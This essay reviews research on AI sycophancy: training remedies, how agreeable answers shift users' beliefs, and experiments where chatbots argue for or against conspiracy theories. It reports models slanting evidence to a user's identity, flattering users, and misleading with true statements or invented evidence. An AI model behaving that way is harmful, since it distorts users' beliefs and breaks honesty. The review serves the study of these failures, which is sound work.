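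The method suits a user who writes "Red meat is harmless", but it may not remove identity labels. The message "I'm vegan. Is red meat harmful?" already contains a question. Under the method's instructions, the model repeats a question unchanged, so the label could easily remain. The model could be told to remove it, but would still have to keep a remark about pregnancy or low iron. Rewriting can also preserve a slant. "The case against red meat is overblown" becomes "Is the case against red meat overblown?", which still suggests an answer.

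### Training a model to ignore the cue

Consistency training is meant to make a model give the same answer with and without a cue, such as a remark that the user likes a particular wrong answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In the simpler one, the developer saves the model's answer to a plain question, then adds a cue to the question and trains the model to give the saved answer anyway. The other version instead trains the model to have similar internal activity on the text the two prompts share.

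When the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided sycophancy 67.8% of the time before training and about 80% of the time after training with either version. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with the simpler version and to 86.7% with the other, a difference too small to mean much. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in these two models.

The saved answers have to come from the model itself. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 reduced its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

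Irpan and colleagues used only questions with known answers, but their method doesn't require knowing the right answer. A developer could save a model's answer to "Does unprocessed red meat cause disease?" and train the model to give the same answer after a user says "I'm vegan" or "I eat meat every day", without deciding which experts are right. This makes the method well suited to contested questions, though its effect on them is still unknown.

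*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* describes an earlier training method that does depend on known answers. It uses artificial examples in which a claim's truth has nothing to do with the user's opinion of it. After training, models repeated users' opinions less often, even on questions without correct answers. The method worked best when the researchers removed claims whose truth the model didn't know. A developer couldn't build such examples from the red meat dispute, but training on settled claims might carry over to it.

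A more invasive approach changes a small part of the model after training. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that this reduced flattery and deference to the user on some tests of Google's small Gemma 2 models, but another method did better on several tests of the larger of the two.

### Instructions and memory

Telling a model not to flatter the user is the simplest remedy, but the evidence on it conflicts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that a short instruction not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs worked better than elaborate reasoning procedures in seven of eight versions of Gemini. In *SWAY* (2026), a direct instruction had the least effect when users sounded most committed, and it made some models more sycophantic. Having models instead reason counterfactually, by considering how they would respond if the user had put things differently,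 brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them.

The two studies used different models, scores and reasoning procedures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A long list of safety steps may give a model more opportunity to justify agreeing with the user, as *The Granularity Gap* suggests, whereas imagining a user with the opposite identity directs its attention to whether its answer changes with the user. For a question about red meat, the model might be instructed to draft one answer for a vegan and another for a meat eater, then remove any difference in how they describe the evidence.

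Instructions given during a conversation may also lose their effect. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) simulated users with delusional beliefs and told the model partway through to be honest. The model challenged the beliefs, then returned to affirming them within a few turns. The same models criticised the claims correctly when given them in isolation. Luthra suspects that the model reverts because of its earlier agreement, which would be another case of continuing the text so far. The samples were small and mostly involved one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

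Limiting memory would remove some cues about the user. A short user profile made three models more agreeable in the MIT and Penn State study, so leaving out that kind of profile should avoid the increase, but deleting full histories might do little to change political explanations. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in a real service that uses memory for requests such as recipes but not for questions about evidence. Limiting memory also wouldn't affect what users reveal in the current conversation or through their writing.

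### Known answers and debatable questions

The remedies have faced quite different questions, and most of the tests used a stated opinion or suggestion as the cue.

| Remedy | Questions with known answers | Debatable questions or matters of opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting claims as questions | No | Yes, including medical topics |
| Consistency training | Yes | No |
| Synthetic training data | Yes, false sums | Yes |
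| Editing a few neurons | Not the main focus | Yes, politics and philosophy |
| Plain instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Not the main focus | Yes, including debate questions |
| Limiting memory in a real service | No | No |

The "debatable" questions used by Dubois and colleagues cover more than contested science. One of the examples they gave for generating questions was empirical, asking whether early risers have better long-term health than night owls, but the set also included questions about matters of taste. No remedy in the table has been tested on a case like the one here, where a user declares a diet, gives no opinion and asks about disputed health research.

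### What the remedies can cost

A model that resists its users may also resist good information. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. In half of the questions, the model had first answered incorrectly and the suggestion was correct, so Opus sometimes kept a wrong answer when offered the right one.

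Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect within a single model, even though they mentioned only the user. A direct change to two small open-weight models had it too. The researchers set 1,000 of each model's billions of adjustable numbers to zero, choosing those that most supported deference to users' false claims. Deference fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A meat eater who pastes in a sound new trial should be able to change what an assistant says about the evidence, and a crude remedy for sycophancy could prevent that.

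The same experiment found no consistent sign that these numbers also contributed to flattery or to validating users' moral views. A developer who stops a model from deferring to false claims therefore can't assume that it will also stop slanting its answers for vegans.

Overcorrection is another risk. In *SWAY*, counterfactual reasoning made Claude Haiku lean against users who expressed medium or high commitment. An assistant that did this on questions about diet would still be adjusting its account of the evidence to the user, but in the opposite direction.

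Consistency training could also remove differences that users need, and Irpan and colleagues warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. If every training example teaches it that "I'm vegan" is irrelevant, it might suggest a beef stew or fail to mention vitamin B12. A developer could guard against this by including examples in which the diet should change the reply, and by testing that the model's verdict stays the same while its meal plans suit the user's diet.

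A consistent answer can still be wrong. The method assumes that the model responds well when the cue is absent. If the default answer overstates the case against red meat, training will lead the model to give every user that overstated answer, and a paired-user test would no longer detect a problem.

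## What agreement does to a user's beliefs

An assistant could describe the evidence on red meat differently to a vegan and a meat eater without doing much harm to either, because they might skim the answer, distrust it or soon forget it. To find out whether such answers change users' beliefs, researchers have to run experiments on people as well as on models.

### Four outcomes that studies often merge

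After a conversation with an assistant, a meat eater who thinks red meat is probably harmless might change their mind and decide that it is harmful. They might keep their view but become more confident in it, going from 60% to 80% sure. They might move to a more extreme position, such as that everyone should eat red meat daily. Or they might become more resistant to later evidence, so that a new trial linking red meat to heart disease persuades them less than it would have before.

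These outcomes can occur separately. A person can be almost certain of a moderate claim, such as that red meat carries a small risk, or can hold an extreme position while doubting it. Polarisation means that two groups have moved apart, so it describes a population rather than any one person.

Greater confidence can be justified. Someone who reads a fair summary of the research on processed meat should probably become more confident that eating it raises the risk of bowel cancer. Belief entrenchment is an increase in confidence, extremity or resistance to counter-evidence without better evidence to justify it. To demonstrate entrenchment, a study therefore has to show both that users' beliefs hardened and that the users learned nothing that would justify the change, and few studies do both.

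### Biased assimilation and identity-protective reasoning

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Every student read about the same two studies, both invented by the researchers, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Students on each side thought the study supporting their own view was better, a tendency known as biased assimilation. They also reported that their views had become more extreme after reading this mixed evidence.

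Later work supports the finding that people judge evidence unevenly better than the finding that their views become more extreme. Lord and colleagues had asked students how far their views had changed. When Miller and colleagues (1993) instead compared people's positions before and after reading, they found much less movement to the extremes. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found that people on both sides generally moved a little in the direction of the evidence they were given.

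Judging evidence unevenly can also be reasonable. If someone has good grounds for a belief, a study that contradicts it is more likely to be flawed than one that agrees with it, just as a thermometer that reads 60°C in a living room is probably broken. Chandra and colleagues present their simulations as part of a line of research showing that perfectly rational people can polarise.

Dan Kahan of Yale proposed a more social explanation, identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends if their group disagrees. In a well-known experiment from 2013, Kahan and colleagues asked about 1,100 Americans to interpret a table of invented results. They told some people that the numbers came from a test of a skin cream, and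 others that they came from a study of gun bans. People who were good with numbers did best on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, they mostly did well when the right answer suited their politics, so their answers split along political lines more than those of less numerate people.

That last finding has not held up well. Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and did not find the extra bias among numerate people. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raised the deeper problem that people with different identities also start with different beliefs. A conservative who doubts a study of gun bans may be protecting an identity, or may find the result implausible given what else they have heard. Most experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

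The same ambiguity applies to a vegan who is quick to accept that red meat is dangerous. An agreeable assistant could strengthen this belief under either explanation, or even if the vegan had no bias.

### What an agreeing answer is worth as evidence

Suppose a vegan thinks it 60% likely that moderate amounts of red meat cause disease, and a meat eater thinks it 40% likely. Each asks an assistant, which agrees with them. Both regard agreement as three times likelier if their view is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives

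new odds = old odds × P(answer if the view is true) / P(answer if the view is false)

The vegan starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, that red meat is harmful. Multiplying by 3 gives 4.5, a probability of about 82%. The meat eater starts with the same odds that red meat is harmless and also ends up about 82% sure, which leaves about an 18% chance that it is harmful. They were 20 points apart and are now 64 points apart, although both reasoned correctly from what they assumed about the assistant.

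If the assistant would have agreed with the users whether or not they were right, the assumption was wrong, and its agreement should not have changed either user's odds. Most assistants probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose an assistant agrees automatically half the time and otherwise follows the evidence, agreeing with 75% of true views and 25% of false ones. Overall, it agrees with 87.5% of true views and 62.5% of false ones, so its agreement should multiply a user's odds by only 1.4.

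| How the assistant answers | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Vegan, starting at 60% | Meat eater, starting at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the evidence | 3 | 82% | 18% |
| Agrees automatically half the time | 1.4 | 68% | 32% |
| Always agrees | 1 | 60% | 40% |

A user who mistakes the assistant in the middle row for the one in the top row becomes 14 points too confident. The error comes from misjudging the source, so it doesn't require wishful thinking.

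The same arithmetic shows how confidence differs from resistance to evidence. If the vegan at 82% later reads a study whose result is three times as likely if red meat is harmless as if it is harmful, the odds should fall from 4.5 to 1.5, which returns the vegan to 60%. A vegan who makes that full adjustment is still giving new evidence its full weight, despite having become more confident earlier. A vegan who fell only to 75% after reading the same study would be resisting it.

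Batista and Griffiths of Princeton develop this reasoning in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their user has some initial information d₀, forms a hypothesis and mentions it to a chatbot, which replies with a further piece of information d₁. An unbiased chatbot draws d₁ from the world as it is. Over many replies, the user comes to favour whichever hypothesis fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were true. If the user doesn't realise this and updates as usual, then for any hypothesis h

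average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

The average covers the hypotheses users might mention and the replies they might get. It means that a population of users is no closer to the truth after talking to the chatbot than before.

Suppose 100 people all think it 60% likely that red meat is harmful. Sixty of them suggest to the chatbot that it is harmful, and 40 suggest that it is harmless. The chatbot gives each person a finding that supports their suggestion 75% of the time, and each finding shifts the person's odds by a factor of 3 in the direction it points. Fifty-five people then receive a finding that points to harm, and their estimates rise to 82%. The other 45 receive one that points the other way, and their estimates fall to 33%. The average is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing, but people who began in agreement now disagree sharply. Anyone who keeps mentioning the same hypothesis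 will become more certain of it.

The calculation assumes that users treat the replies as a fair sample. Knowing that the replies may be biased helps users but may not fully protect them. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy they tested. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning users that it might be sycophantic each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it. Warned users still had to work out both what was true and how much the chatbot was flattering them from the same replies.

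Chandra and colleagues seem too pessimistic in one respect when they regard their ideal reasoner as the most robust user we could hope for. Their reasoner takes full account of every reply, while a real person may ignore most of what a chatbot tells them and so be better protected against its bad advice.

### A guessing game with numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants gave a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that followed the rule. Half of the participants finished the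 study within 5.4 minutes.

The chatbot came in five versions. The first chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "goes up by two". The second chose sequences that did not fit it, such as 2-8-14. The third used a fixed list of random even numbers. The fourth had no instructions about how to choose sequences, and the fifth had instructions to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

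| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Enthusiastic praise | 11.8% | not reported separately |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw only sequences that fitted their guess became surer of it, including those whose guess was wrong, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points. The results for finding the rule are less clear. People who saw random sequences found it far more often than those who used the ordinary chatbot, but the difference between people shown sequences that fitted their guess (8.4% found the rule) and those shown sequences that broke it (14.1%) could be due to chance. More people also dropped out before the final rating in the random group (16.1%) than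 in the group whose guesses were confirmed (1.8%).

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot behaved much like one built to confirm people's guesses. Flattery may not be the reason. Anyone asked to continue from 2-4-6 might offer 8-10-12 because it is the obvious next example. The researchers list several possible causes besides a learned habit of agreeing, including a tendency to treat a request for help as a request for verification. The effect on the user is the same whatever the cause, because obvious examples leave a wrong guess uncorrected.

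People also produce this effect themselves through the way they word web searches. Batista and Griffiths cite Leung and Urminsky (2025), who found that people often type "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" when they could type "caffeine health effects". They get results that match their wording and grow more confident, without realising that the search was one-sided. A vegan who asks an assistant about "the dangers of red meat" could have the same experience even if the assistant knew nothing about their diet.

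The game was abstract, and participants had little reason to resist changing their minds. They had no long-held opinions about three even numbers, and their friends would not think less of them for changing their answer.

### Conversations about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on topics about which people do have long-held opinions. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their perspective, some with a version instructed to question it, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation.

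The affirming version raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation about a subject whose arguments most Americans have heard many times. The ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers.

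*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the other two experiments. One, with 1,019 people, switched to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The other, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to find out which part of sycophancy causes its effects. Some of the affirming chatbots gave facts that supported the user, while others only expressed approval. The researchers divided the challenging chatbots in the same way.

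People who talked to an affirming chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a challenging one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Approval mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Because the comparison is between affirming and challenging chatbots, it doesn't show how much of the difference in attitudes came from agreement alone. Still, it suggests that the choice of facts affects beliefs more than a warm tone does.

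An experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates, supports the same conclusion. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) independently varied whether an AI search tool gave information for or against the system and whether its tone was neutral or highly flattering. One-sided information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller but significant effect. The researchers chose ranked-choice voting partly because few people know much about it. Many people who ask about the health effects of red meat probably know little about that subject too.

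If an assistant influences users' beliefs mainly through the facts it selects, the difference between two true but slanted answers about red meat becomes more worrying, and compliments to a vegan on their choices become less so. A developer could then remove all flattery from the assistant's tone, and the assistant would still have most of its influence on beliefs.

### When an agreeable assistant brings people together

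*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a very different result for everyday decisions. In the study, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices, sharing money with a stranger and judging a public policy. In each task, they first indicated which way they were leaning, then made their decision either straight away or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and another had extra instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

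The ordinary version was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the direction the person already leaned. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no conversation. Without a chatbot, the two sides' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Point estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The researchers had asked 249 experts to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move apart.

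The more flattering version raised the share of supportive considerations to 77%, and the effect disappeared. People who used it ended up about as far apart as people who didn't use a chatbot. Flattery therefore did push people apart, but in the ordinary version a stronger influence, which Conlon and Schwardmann think was information, brought them closer together. A person leaning towards a risky investment has usually thought of the reasons for it already, so one good reason against it may matter more than several familiar ones in favour. Consistent with this, people's errors in tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they used the ordinary chatbot.

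People also became more certain that they had decided well, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the other tasks. The same people had moved towards the other side and, where there was a correct answer, had become more accurate. Their added certainty might have looked like entrenchment in a study that measured nothing else. The more flattering version raised certainty further and appeared to reduce errors less, which is closer to what critics of sycophancy fear.

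This study and the number game are easier to reconcile than they look. The ordinary chatbot in the game offered hardly anything that could disprove a wrong guess, whereas 38% of the considerations raised in the decision tasks went against the person's leaning. Rathje and colleagues also found no significant rise in extremity with the ordinary model. It seems an assistant can noticeably favor the user's side without hardening their views, provided it still mentions the main opposing points. Nobody has established how many such points are enough, and the number surely depends on how good they are.

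### Whether people notice, and whether they like it

Many users apparently don't recognise when an assistant is being agreeable, and so don't discount what it tells them. In the political experiments, people saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A user who agrees with an answer has little reason to look for a slant in it. Chandra and colleagues also cite several studies in which people did detect flattery. Some became more sceptical, while others found the flattery acceptable or even welcome.

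Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary one, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement. Two hundred people each talked with one version about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The discussions averaged between three and four exchanges.

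People rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Yet the two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one. In separate tests, the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time, so people may have had as much agreement as they wanted. The objective version also differed in tone, so it is unclear from this study whether people disliked its independence or its tone.

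People changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of the discussions, and this rate hardly varied between versions. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, again with no significant difference between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, though this difference is less certain after accounting for the number of comparisons. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed changes as small as those Rathje and colleagues found.

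Other studies seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy, mostly because they compare it with different things. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. The neutral chatbot was less agreeable than ordinary products because a second model had removed any validating language from its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one, and people found the flattering one less useful and less enjoyable.

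People therefore seem to want roughly as much agreement as assistants already provide. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that adding sycophancy to an already friendly chatbot made it seem less authentic and reduced trust. This preference removes one reason to expect assistants to become more flattering, but it also means that a developer who makes an assistant more independent than its competitors may lose users, even if its answers are better.

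### Personal conflicts, and three weeks of use

The largest effects of agreement found so far concern people's quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who had a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who had a non-sycophantic one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic version changing people's minds.

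Conditions for flattery are unusually favourable when a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel. The chatbot has only one side of the story and no independent evidence, and the user cares a great deal about having behaved well. These conditions apply less strongly to red meat, where the chatbot can draw on hundreds of published studies.

Nearly all of these experiments involved a single session, but Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks. Their study had 1,364 participants, including a control group that used no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o about personal matters, including some where they were neglecting their sleep or coping with stress in unhealthy ways.

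Over the three weeks, the certainty of people using the sycophantic version stayed flat or fell slightly, and it did not differ significantly from that of people using the neutral version. This suggests that agreement does not steadily build confidence. Nor were they less humble about their opinions. But their view of their relationships did change. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

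This is good evidence against a rapid general rise in certainty. It is weaker evidence about any single belief, because participants chose a topic from a list of 16 at each session and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. A vegan who asks about meat every few weeks, using an assistant that remembers their diet, is in a different situation. If they treated each agreeing answer as new evidence that tripled the odds that their belief was true, three answers would raise their confidence from 60% to almost 98%. The answers would all rest on the same research, so they should count roughly once. We don't know whether people make this mistake over months of ordinary use.

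### Resistance to correction

Of the four outcomes, resistance to later evidence has been studied least. The closest result comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), which tested novices' understanding before and after they used a chatbot to help with technical problems. Their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct more often with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a highly sycophantic one.

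But this isn't quite resistance, because the people with the sycophantic chatbot may never have received the correction, and they might have accepted it at once from someone else. To test resistance, researchers would have to give everyone the same strong evidence some time after the conversation and see whether those who had heard agreement changed their beliefs less. For red meat, they could show all participants the same new trial a week later. This step would take little extra work, and without it, claims that flattery makes people resistant to evidence go beyond the findings.

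Beliefs may also strengthen for good reasons. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that in 28.7% of all responses, people became more confident in a belief after the AI confirmed it. In the fact-checking part of the study, the AI always gave correct evidence, so people who became more confident after it agreed with them were usually right to do so.

### From these experiments to red meat

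None of these experiments gave a vegan and a meat eater different accounts of disputed health research, so applying their results here takes some care. Extremity rose most clearly with chatbots instructed to affirm the user. Dinesh complained about ordinary ChatGPT, and ordinary models had no significant effect on political extremity and made people's decisions more similar. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found it about as sycophantic as the average. An assistant that mentions both the cancer studies and the inconclusive trials, but says slightly more about whichever suits the user, would probably do little to entrench anyone's view of red meat.

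An answer that leaves out one side would be more likely to affect a user's beliefs, and such an answer is easy to write about contested science. There are enough respectable studies of red meat to fill a reply favoring either side, and a reader who doesn't know the field can't tell what is missing. Political experiments may understate this danger, since people who discuss gun control already know many of the opposing arguments. The strong effect of one-sided information about ranked-choice voting may be a better guide to what happens with an unfamiliar health question.

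There are also reasons to expect less entrenchment about health. By Kahan's reasoning, being wrong about climate change does a person little harm, because their own opinion has no effect on the climate. Being wrong about their own diet could make them ill, so they have more reason to want the truth. They can also ask a doctor. On the other hand, the risk is a few cases per 1,000 people over many years, so no one can learn from experience that they misjudged it. For a committed vegan, the social consequences of doubting that meat is unhealthy may feel more real than that risk.

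Identity-consistent answers could also be harder to resist than ordinary flattery because users have less reason to suspect them. In most of these experiments, people told the chatbot what they thought, so they could suspect that it was agreeing to please them. A vegan who asks a neutral question, and whose diet appears only in the assistant's stored memory, has expressed no opinion for it to agree with. The answer looks like an independent finding that matches what they already believed, so they have every reason to trust it fully. In the worked example, they would be the user who moves to 82% when they should have stayed at 60%.

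## What disagreement and argument do to a user's beliefs

Suppose a vegan asks about red meat and the assistant replies that the case against it is weaker than many people think. The vegan might be persuaded at least a little, as people have been in most experiments with AI. This could happen even if they resent the argument and think the assistant is biased, which seems likely because people in the political experiments judged chatbots that challenged them to be highly biased. They might also dismiss the argument and not change their mind at all.

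### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often treated conspiracy theories as the standard example of beliefs that evidence can't change, because the theories seem to meet psychological needs and tie people to a group. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this view on 2,190 Americans, who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo each person's description and instructed it to argue against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the AI about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

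Belief fell by about 20%. In the first of the two main experiments, ratings on a 0-to-100 scale fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27.4% of people ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Two months later, the drop had not measurably shrunk.

People who said their theory was extremely important to their beliefs are the closest match to a committed vegan. Their beliefs also shifted, but only by about 6 points, with an error range of almost 0 to 11. Attachment to a belief seems to weaken an argument's effect but not eliminate it.

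The AI argued mainly with facts, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true. A few people (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The AI had instructions to argue against these too, but these people's beliefs did not weaken significantly. There were too few of them to prove much, but the result is what we would expect if people were responding to the quality of the argument.

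### The same method with the sides reversed

AI may be just as good at talking people into a belief as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. The table gives the average change in belief in the first three experiments, in points out of 100.

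| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. Yet without the accuracy instruction, the AI changed beliefs as much on average when it argued for the theories as when it argued against them. Very large changes were more common when it argued against them. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, and they did not see the AI that made them as more biased.

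The accuracy instruction weakened the misleading side in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it started presenting accurate facts. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the usual effect, and it mostly did so by paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Across all four experiments, people's politics was not reliably related to how much their beliefs changed. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions.

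After the AI had argued for a theory, a second conversation revealed that it had misled the person and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This result is useful because studies of flattery have hardly tested resistance to later evidence, and here a belief that an AI had just strengthened was easily reversed. However, the correction came immediately and included an admission of deceit, and a user who has heard agreeable answers about meat for a year won't get that kind of correction.

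### What makes an argument persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular side and varied how it argued.

The best strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people's opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. Information about the user, such as their existing opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.4 points on average. A generic answer full of relevant evidence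 might therefore persuade a vegan nearly as well as one written for vegans.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because models that make many claims run out of accurate ones.

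Lin and colleagues tried the method on elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes their main experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, a small effect but larger than that of a typical political advertisement. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The AI was more persuasive with people who opposed its candidate than with existing supporters, whose support had less room to rise. These effects occurred even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

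Factual claims again worked better than most other tactics, though some were inaccurate. In several countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suspect an imbalance in the models' knowledge. A similar imbalance could exist for diet. If a model's training text contains more careful writing against red meat than for it, the model's case for meat might contain more mistakes, and a vegan would have good reason to discount some of it.

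### Vaccines, climate and meat

Health beliefs may be harder to change than beliefs about distant events. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) point out that the most common topic in the 2024 conspiracy study was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which has little bearing on anyone's life today. They instead had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Belief fell by about 7 points, noticeably less than in the 2024 study, and 12% of people went from believing the theory to doubting it.

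Even simple software has shifted attitudes to vaccines. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, recruited British people who were neutral or opposed to the vaccines and let them choose questions from a scripted dialogue. Their attitudes and their intentions to get vaccinated both improved, by about as much as in an earlier French study.

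Results on climate change are less consistent. In a GPT-3 experiment reported by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the people least supportive of the facts about climate change rated the chatbot at least half a point lower out of five than others did, yet their views moved about 6% towards the supportive end of the scale. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, a *Nature Climate Change* summary of later research, describes ChatGPT's effects on sceptics as modest, inconsistent across studies and prone to fade.

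One reason may be that many doubts about climate change aren't about facts. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* asked people for their main reservation, and 1,947 gave one. The most common was that the causes are natural (15%), and the second most common was feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%). A chart of temperatures could address the doubt about causes, but it might make people who already feel overwhelmed feel worse.

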